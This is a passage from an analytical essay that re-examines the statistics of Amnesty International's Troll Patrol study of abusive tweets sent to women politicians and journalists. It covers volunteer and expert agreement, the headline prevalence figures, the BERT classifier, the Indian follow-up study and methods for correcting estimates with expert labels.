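Delisle and colleagues measured the volunteers' accuracy as if they were a classifier, again counting both Problematic and Abusive as positive. The experts confirmed 41% of the tweets the volunteers flagged (a precision of 0.41), and the volunteers flagged 53% of the tweets the experts considered positive (a recall of 0.53).

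The experts considered about 1 tweet in 14 abusive or problematic, according to Amnesty International. For 1,000 typical tweets, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Experts: positive | Experts: No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteers: positive** | 37 | 53 | 90 |
| **Volunteers: No** | 33 | 877 | 910 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The volunteers and the experts agree on 914 of the 1,000 tweets, but most of the tweets that the volunteers flag as hostile are not flagged by the experts. The volunteers miss 33 of the 70 tweets that the experts flag and add 53 others. These errors partly cancel out, giving the volunteers a total of 90, about 29% too high by the experts' standard. A count of hostile tweets can therefore be more accurate than the labels on individual tweets.

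Precision and recall depend on how many volunteers must flag a tweet before it counts as positive. Requiring more volunteers usually raises precision and lowers recall. Delisle and colleagues reported both at the threshold with the highest F1 score, which was 0.46. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They chose the threshold using the same expert labels, so the result slightly favours the volunteers.

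Another figure, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90, sounds much better. It means that in about 90% of pairs containing one tweet the experts considered positive and one they did not, the volunteers rated the positive one as more hostile, with ties counted as half. Volunteers could rank tweets well and still have low precision because ordinary tweets are so numerous. In the table, they wrongly flag only 53 of 930 ordinary tweets, less than 6%, but these outnumber the 37 tweets they flag correctly.

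The experts' sample was also small for estimating recall. About half of it came from the ordinary group, which represents nearly all tweets on Twitter and so gets nearly all the weight in the estimate. At the rate the experts found, 500 such tweets would include only about 30 positive ones, and the recall of 0.53 depends mainly on those. It could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, or by more if the experts' sample was 568 tweets.

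No one could have scored close to 1. If the experts' kappa of 0.54 applied to the yes-or-no question on typical tweets, one expert judged against another would have precision and recall of only about 0.57. This estimate is rough because kappa varies so much with the mix of answers, but it makes the volunteers' scores of 0.41 and 0.53 look better.

### Error or difference of opinion

Volunteers may disagree because some of them made mistakes, or because they really differ in what they find abusive. Amnesty should average out disagreement caused by mistakes, but averaging out real differences loses information.

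Volunteers probably made some mistakes. Amnesty gave everyone the same definitions, but volunteers spent only about 14 seconds on each label and often judged politics in a country they did not know. The experts' higher scores also suggest that people who know the definitions apply them more consistently, though two of the experts were colleagues and may have shared a point of view. If the errors are random, more labels would reduce their effect. By the Spearman-Brown formula, using six volunteers per tweet instead of one would raise the reliability from 0.35 to 0.76. More labels would not fix an error that most volunteers share, such as calling rude tweets problematic when the experts would not.

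The disagreements may reflect real differences in judgement, because the definitions depend on whether content is "hurtful or hostile", and people who understand these words can still draw the line in different places. A majority vote hides the minority view. If one volunteer in three recognises a coded racist insult, the majority label is No, the same as if nobody had objected. Delisle and colleagues wrote of "the personal variability of abuse perception", but they used majority votes to compare classifiers.

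Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, argue for preserving annotators' disagreement in the data. They ran a pilot on political hate speech in India for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative. They compare labelling to an opinion poll on each post, and propose training a classifier to predict the whole distribution of answers instead of the majority's. A platform could then moderate more leniently where people disagree. Their annotators chose whether to remove each post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or promote it, rather than classifying its content. This makes people weigh harm against free speech for every post, which Troll Patrol's volunteers did not have to do when they labelled a tweet "Problematic".

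In the pilot, 17 people labelled 333 tweets, with at least 11 labels on each. Most annotators considered 15 of the tweets unclassifiable. They agreed unanimously on only 39 of the other 318. On 109, some answers were three steps apart on a four-step scale, meaning one person wanted to remove the tweet and another wanted to promote it. Annotators disagreed even more about memes. Twenty people labelled 355 memes, and of the 346 they could classify, 27 received unanimous answers and 207 received answers three steps apart.

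These numbers exaggerate the typical disagreement, because with so many annotators a single eccentric or careless answer is enough to break unanimity. By comparison, a kappa of 0.26 implies that about four in five Troll Patrol tweets with three labels were unanimous, mostly for No. The Indian annotators were also not representative of the public, since ten of the 17 came from West Bengal and only five were women. The pilot shows that people disagree about some political posts far more than others, but not that their disagreements reflect stable opinions. Chakraborti and colleagues planned to consult local experts as a check, though they doubted that anyone can be called an expert where opinion matters so much.

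Language models can now label posts, but they do not settle disagreements over the labels. In the small project *hatespeech AI biases 2026*, two people and two models, Grok and Claude, each relabelled the same 500 posts from Twitter and Gab as normal, offensive or hate speech. According to the project's *Annotation* page, its members did the human labelling themselves after studying how laws and platforms define hate speech. The two people agreed 72.6% of the time overall, but only 50.6% for hate speech. Grok labelled 237 posts, almost half, as hate speech, and had a far lower threshold for harmful content than the people did. A model can label millions of tweets very consistently by applying one threshold, but that consistency is not evidence that the threshold is right.

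Amnesty could have tested the two explanations by showing some volunteers the same tweet twice, weeks apart. Volunteers who changed their answer would probably have made a mistake at least once, while those who gave the same unusual answer both times would more likely have a different view. The team also had data on the volunteers' gender and location, which could have shown whether particular groups judged the same tweets differently. In 2018 it was still debating whether publishing those data would be ethical.

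## From labels to published figures

Amnesty International's headline finding was that 7.1% of the tweets sent to the 778 women were abusive or problematic, which amounted to 1.1 million in the year, or one every 30 seconds. Amnesty also gave separate totals for politicians and journalists, which can be used to check the headline figures.

| | Politicians | Journalists | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 324 | 454 | 778 |
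| Share problematic | 5.85% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Share abusive | 1.27% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Abusive or problematic mentions | 867,136 | 225,766 | 1,092,902 |
| All mentions (calculated) | 12.2 million | 3.2 million | 15.4 million |
| Abusive or problematic mentions per woman per day (calculated) | 7.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

A year has 31.5 million seconds, so 1,092,902 mentions average one every 29 seconds. The calculated total of 15.4 million mentions is higher than the 14.5 million tweets because some tweets name several of the women. There are 1.06 mentions per tweet, the same as in the labels collected by August 2018.

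The 1.1 million is therefore a count of mentions, although Amnesty's publicity called them tweets. If tweets that mention several women are as hostile as the rest, the number of tweets would be about 1.03 million, or one every 31 seconds. Counting only abusive mentions lowers the figure much more, to about 193,000, or one every 2 minutes and 43 seconds.

### Whose labels produced the 7.1%

Element AI used the volunteers' labels both to estimate how common abuse was and to train a classifier, but press accounts treated these as a single task. Fortune (2018) reported that Cornebise's team used machine learning to extrapolate the volunteers' analysis to all 14.5 million tweets, and Amnesty International's press release (2018) gave a similar account.

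A weighted average of the labelled sample is enough to estimate a percentage without a new classifier, just as a pollster can estimate a national vote without predicting how each citizen will vote. Element AI could have run a classifier on only the 2.2 million tweets whose text it had, out of 14.5 million. Delisle and colleagues were still considering both approaches when they wrote their paper. But Amnesty later said that the new classifier flagged 2 tweets in 14, so an uncorrected count of its flags would have given about 14%, not 7.1%.

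In its findings, Amnesty International wrote only that Element AI extrapolated from "a subset of the Decoders and experts' categorization". The best evidence of what this meant comes from the later Indian study. Amnesty International India said it used the 2018 method, which averages the volunteers' votes instead of taking the majority answer for each tweet. If 30% of the volunteers who read each of ten tweets call it abusive, the result is 30% abuse. The result would be the same if every volunteer had called three of the tweets abusive and none of them had called the other seven abusive.

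If Element AI did the same in 2018, 7.1% is the chance that a randomly chosen volunteer would object to a randomly chosen mention. The share of mentions that most volunteers found hostile would then probably be nearer 5%, given how often the volunteers disagreed.

The raw label counts are compatible with this reading. Before weighting, about 10.4% of the August labels were Problematic or Abusive. If the old classifier flagged 3% of all tweets, and volunteers objected to flagged tweets 22% of the time and to other tweets 6.6% of the time, weighting would reduce the 10.4% to 7.1%. Both rates are plausible, though other combinations would give a different total.

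However, Amnesty also wrote that its experts identified 1 tweet in 14 as abusive or problematic, which is 7.1%, the same as the headline figure. Element AI may have adjusted the volunteers' results to match the experts', the two rates may have coincided, or someone may have reused the headline figure as the experts' rate. The findings and the technical paper don't show which explanation is correct.

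The answer affects the headline. Precision multiplied by the number of tweets the volunteers flagged gives the number they flagged correctly, and so does recall multiplied by the number the experts flagged. Setting these equal gives

**expert rate = volunteer rate × precision / recall = 7.1% × 0.41 / 0.53 = 5.5%**

If the 7.1% came from the volunteers, the experts would have found about 845,000 abusive or problematic mentions, or one every 37 seconds. This conversion is rough because the precision and recall apply to tweets above a particular cut-off, while the 7.1% is probably an average of votes. Recall could also be off by 15 percentage points, which alone would put the expert rate anywhere from 4.3% to 7.7%, so the experts might have arrived at 7.1% too.

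Amnesty drew confidence intervals on its charts and referred readers to a separate methodology note for margins of error. These margins normally cover only chance differences in which tweets are sampled. The Indian team calculated its own by bootstrapping. It drew 100 new samples at random from its labelled tweets, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the result varied. This shows how the result might have differed with other tweets, but it doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels, because the tweets keep the same labels in every new sample. In Troll Patrol, the sampling error was about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the possible gap between volunteers and experts.

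### The 84% figure and other comparisons

Amnesty reported that black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in "abusive or problematic tweets", but its own table does not support that wording.

| Women | Problematic | Abusive | Both | Both, compared with white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% | |
| Latinx | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 29% lower |
| Asian | 5.7% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 1% higher |
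| Mixed race | 5.8% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 4% higher |
| Black | 8.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 63% higher |

The 84% figure fits abusive tweets alone, because 2.2 divided by 1.2 is 1.83 and rounding explains the small difference. For abusive and problematic tweets combined, the excess is about 63%. Amnesty International stated the comparison correctly elsewhere in the findings, as 84% more abusive tweets and 60% more problematic ones, but made the mistake in the summary, which more people will have read.

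Amnesty also reported that women of colour as a group were 34% more likely than white women to be targeted. The wording again varies between "abusive or problematic" and "abusive", and the findings do not include the number of mentions for each group, which is needed to tell which version is right. Either way, black women account for nearly all of the difference. Without them, the rate for women of colour would be at most 7.1%, barely above the rate for white women.

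The findings also include the sentence "Most of the abuse was racist (70% more than white women)". A group can receive 70% more racist abuse than another even if most of the abuse it receives is not racist. Racism accounted for 8% of the volunteers' type answers overall. If the share for white women was no higher than 8%, a share 70% larger would be at most about 14%. Other claims about types of abuse have a similarly weak basis. Amnesty reported that Latinx women were 81% more likely than white women to receive physical threats, although they received less abuse overall. Physical threats were rare, and volunteers often disagreed about the type of abuse.

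Amnesty assigned each woman to an ethnic group using diversity studies, public profiles, articles by or about her, and Wikipedia. It called this classification crude and said it may not match how the women identify themselves. A more serious problem is that a few women, such as Diane Abbott, a black MP, can dominate a group's average, and the findings don't include a comparison that leaves out the most-mentioned women. The excess for black women is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But it applies to tweets that mentioned these particular women, and part of it may reflect the individuals, their jobs and their prominence.

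The political comparisons match the published table. Left-leaning politicians had a combined rate of 7.62%, 23% higher than the 6.19% for right-leaning ones. Among journalists the pattern was reversed. Those at right-leaning outlets had a rate of 10.78%, 64% higher than the 6.57% at left-leaning outlets. Amnesty also reported that women on the left received 15% more abuse overall, but that figure mostly reflects politicians, who received almost four-fifths of the mentions. Amnesty classified the women by party or employer, so a left-wing columnist at the Daily Mail would count as right-leaning.

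None of these figures shows whether women received more abuse than men, because, as Fortune noted, the study did not include men. Evidence on British politicians suggests that which sex receives more depends on the kind of abuse. *MP Twitter Engagement and Abuse Post-first COVID-19 Lockdown in the UK* (2021) covered replies to MPs from June to December 2020. On most days a larger share of replies to men than to women was abusive, as Gorrell and colleagues had found for 2017, although women had the higher rate for a time in November. But women headed the list of MPs who received the most gendered abuse, led by Margaret Hodge, with sexist language in 196 of the 820 abusive replies she received. An overall rate like Amnesty's 7.1% would not have shown this difference even if the study had included men.

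### The classifier

Element AI's new classifier was built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text and released in 2018. BERT turns a tweet into 768 numbers that represent its wording in context. Because BERT might handle unusual insults poorly, the team added a second component with a vocabulary of about 2,300 words: 1,300 from a public list of possibly abusive words, and the 1,000 most overrepresented in the tweets that volunteers had labelled abusive. This component produced another 128 numbers. A small neural network combined all 896 and classified the tweet as positive or not. The team trained the system on 90% of the volunteers' labelled tweets and kept the rest for adjustment and testing.

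Delisle and colleagues compared it with the volunteers and with four existing tools, using the experts' labels as the standard. Two of the tools had not appeared in Amnesty's earlier work: Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, and a hate speech classifier that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
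|---|---|---|---|---|
| New BERT classifier | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Volunteers | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Perspective API | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Amnesty's old Naive Bayes classifier | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Crimson Hexagon's sentiment labels | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | not given |

The new classifier matched the experts' labels about as well as the volunteers did. Its lead of 0.01 in F1 is meaningless with so few expert labels, and the volunteers did slightly better on average precision, which summarises performance across all cut-offs. A classifier trained on the volunteers' answers can do as well as the volunteers if some of their mistakes were random, because a model that learns from many thousands of labels can average those mistakes out.

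The classifier may also have had an unfair advantage. The tweets the experts labelled all came from the set that volunteers had labelled, and 90% of that set was training data. Delisle and colleagues do not say whether they removed the experts' tweets before training. If they did not, the classifier had been trained on most of the test tweets, along with the volunteers' labels for them.

Amnesty publicly described the result as "about a 50% accuracy level", explaining that the model identified 2 tweets in 14 as abusive or problematic where the experts identified 1. This does not match the published scores. If the experts flag 100 of 1,400 tweets, a classifier with a recall of 0.44 finds 44 of them. With a precision of 0.50, those 44 are half of everything it flags, so it flags 88 tweets, slightly fewer than the experts. By Amnesty's ratio it would flag 200, and with a precision of 0.50 it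 would then have to find all 100 of the tweets the experts flagged. Amnesty may have been describing a lower cut-off or a later model, or someone may have taken a precision of 50% to mean that the model flags twice as many tweets as it should.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, a team could build such a classifier without hundreds of thousands of labels, because general-purpose language models can apply a written definition directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies text according to a moderation policy supplied as input, so a platform can change its definition of abuse by editing the policy. Many current models can also read images and the conversation around a post, which Element AI's classifier could not do.

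A modern model would probably beat 0.47 on Troll Patrol's data, but it would still run into the disagreement among the experts themselves.

### What happened to the data

Delisle and colleagues noted that Twitter's terms restricted publishing the tweets' text, but Amnesty still planned to release the labels and the tweets' web addresses. When the findings came out in December 2018, Amnesty offered a public demonstration of the classifier for three weeks but did not mention a way to download the labels. A list of web addresses would be of limited use today because Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

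Amnesty tried to reuse the labels internally in 2019, when the team behind Troll Patrol India added some of the English tweets to the training data for a new filter. The filter then marked about 90% of a sample as abusive. Amnesty International India suspected this happened because the training data contained equal numbers of abusive and ordinary tweets, but it had no time to investigate and left the old labels out.

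Troll Patrol India used the method again to study tweets mentioning 95 women politicians from March to May 2019, around the country's general election. Volunteers labelled a random sample of 114,716 of the roughly 7 million tweets, and the study estimated that 10.5% were problematic and 3.3% abusive, or 13.8% in total. The team also showed volunteers 27,758 tweets from a more experimental selection but left these out of the statistics, so it did not need the correction that Element AI had made for added tweets in the 2018 study.

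Amnesty International India concluded that Indian women politicians experienced "substantially higher" abuse than those in the UK and the US, at 13.8% against 7.1%. It acknowledged that the election might explain part of the gap, since the earlier study covered a whole year. There are several other reasons for caution:

- **Prominence.** Troll Patrol left out women with more than a million followers, while the Indian selection criteria included no such limit. The ten most-mentioned Indian politicians received 74.1% of the mentions and had a rate of 14.8%. The rate for the others was 10.8%.
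- **Volunteers and languages.** More than half of the Indian study's volunteers were from India, many of them students, and they judged tweets in nine languages. Their kappa was 0.17, compared with 0.26 in the earlier study.
- **Missing tweets.** The Indian team collected its data around the time of the election, so fewer abusive tweets had time to disappear.

The 10.8% for less prominent politicians is well above 7.1%, so the follower limit cannot explain the whole gap. The remaining difference could reflect more abuse in India, the election, or volunteers who used a different standard for abuse. Separating these explanations would require the same volunteers to label tweets from both studies, or at least tweets from comparable election periods.

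For the original study, the Indian report also gives rates of 7.2% for women politicians in the UK and 7.9% for those in the US, yet it repeats the combined rate of 7.1%. An average cannot be lower than both of its parts, and rounding could reconcile the numbers only if fewer than 3% of the mentions were of American politicians. That is implausible, because the group included nearly every woman in Congress. The country figures probably come from a different calculation.

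### Correcting an estimate with expert labels

Later researchers have combined software and human judgement more systematically. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used both to find Reddit comments that broke widely shared rules, then estimated how common such comments were by bootstrapping. It also aimed to measure how many comments moderators had removed, which Troll Patrol could not do for Twitter.

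A more general method, prediction-powered inference, appeared in 2023 in work by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. It combines a large set of cheap, imperfect labels with a small set of trusted ones. For Troll Patrol, the cheap labels would be the volunteers' and the trusted ones the experts':

**estimate = average volunteer label + average of (expert label − volunteer label)**

The first average covers all the tweets the volunteers labelled, and the second only those the experts labelled too. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 typical tweets, the volunteers flagged 90. The experts rejected 53 of those and flagged 33 others that the volunteers had missed. The correction is 3.3% − 5.3% = −2.0%, which brings the volunteers' 9.0% down to the experts' 7.0%. Judged by the experts' standard, the estimate is unbiased however poor the volunteers' labels are, as long as the tweets the experts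 labelled are a random sample or are weighted correctly. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call difference estimation.

The method removes bias, but it cannot make weak labels informative. With 1,000 expert labels and the error rates in the illustration, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.93 percentage points, compared with 0.81 using the experts' labels alone. Adding the volunteers' labels would therefore make the result less precise. A later version of the method would avoid this by weighting the volunteers' labels according to their accuracy. Here the weight would be a little over a third, and the standard error would fall to 0.73.

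Amnesty could have applied such a correction in 2018, since it already had the expert labels and the weights. The estimate would have had a known standard, but a margin of about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 10,000 expert labels without help from volunteers, and about 8,200 with it. In this illustration, the volunteers' answers have a correlation of 0.42 with the experts'. A language model with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number of expert labels needed to about 3,600.
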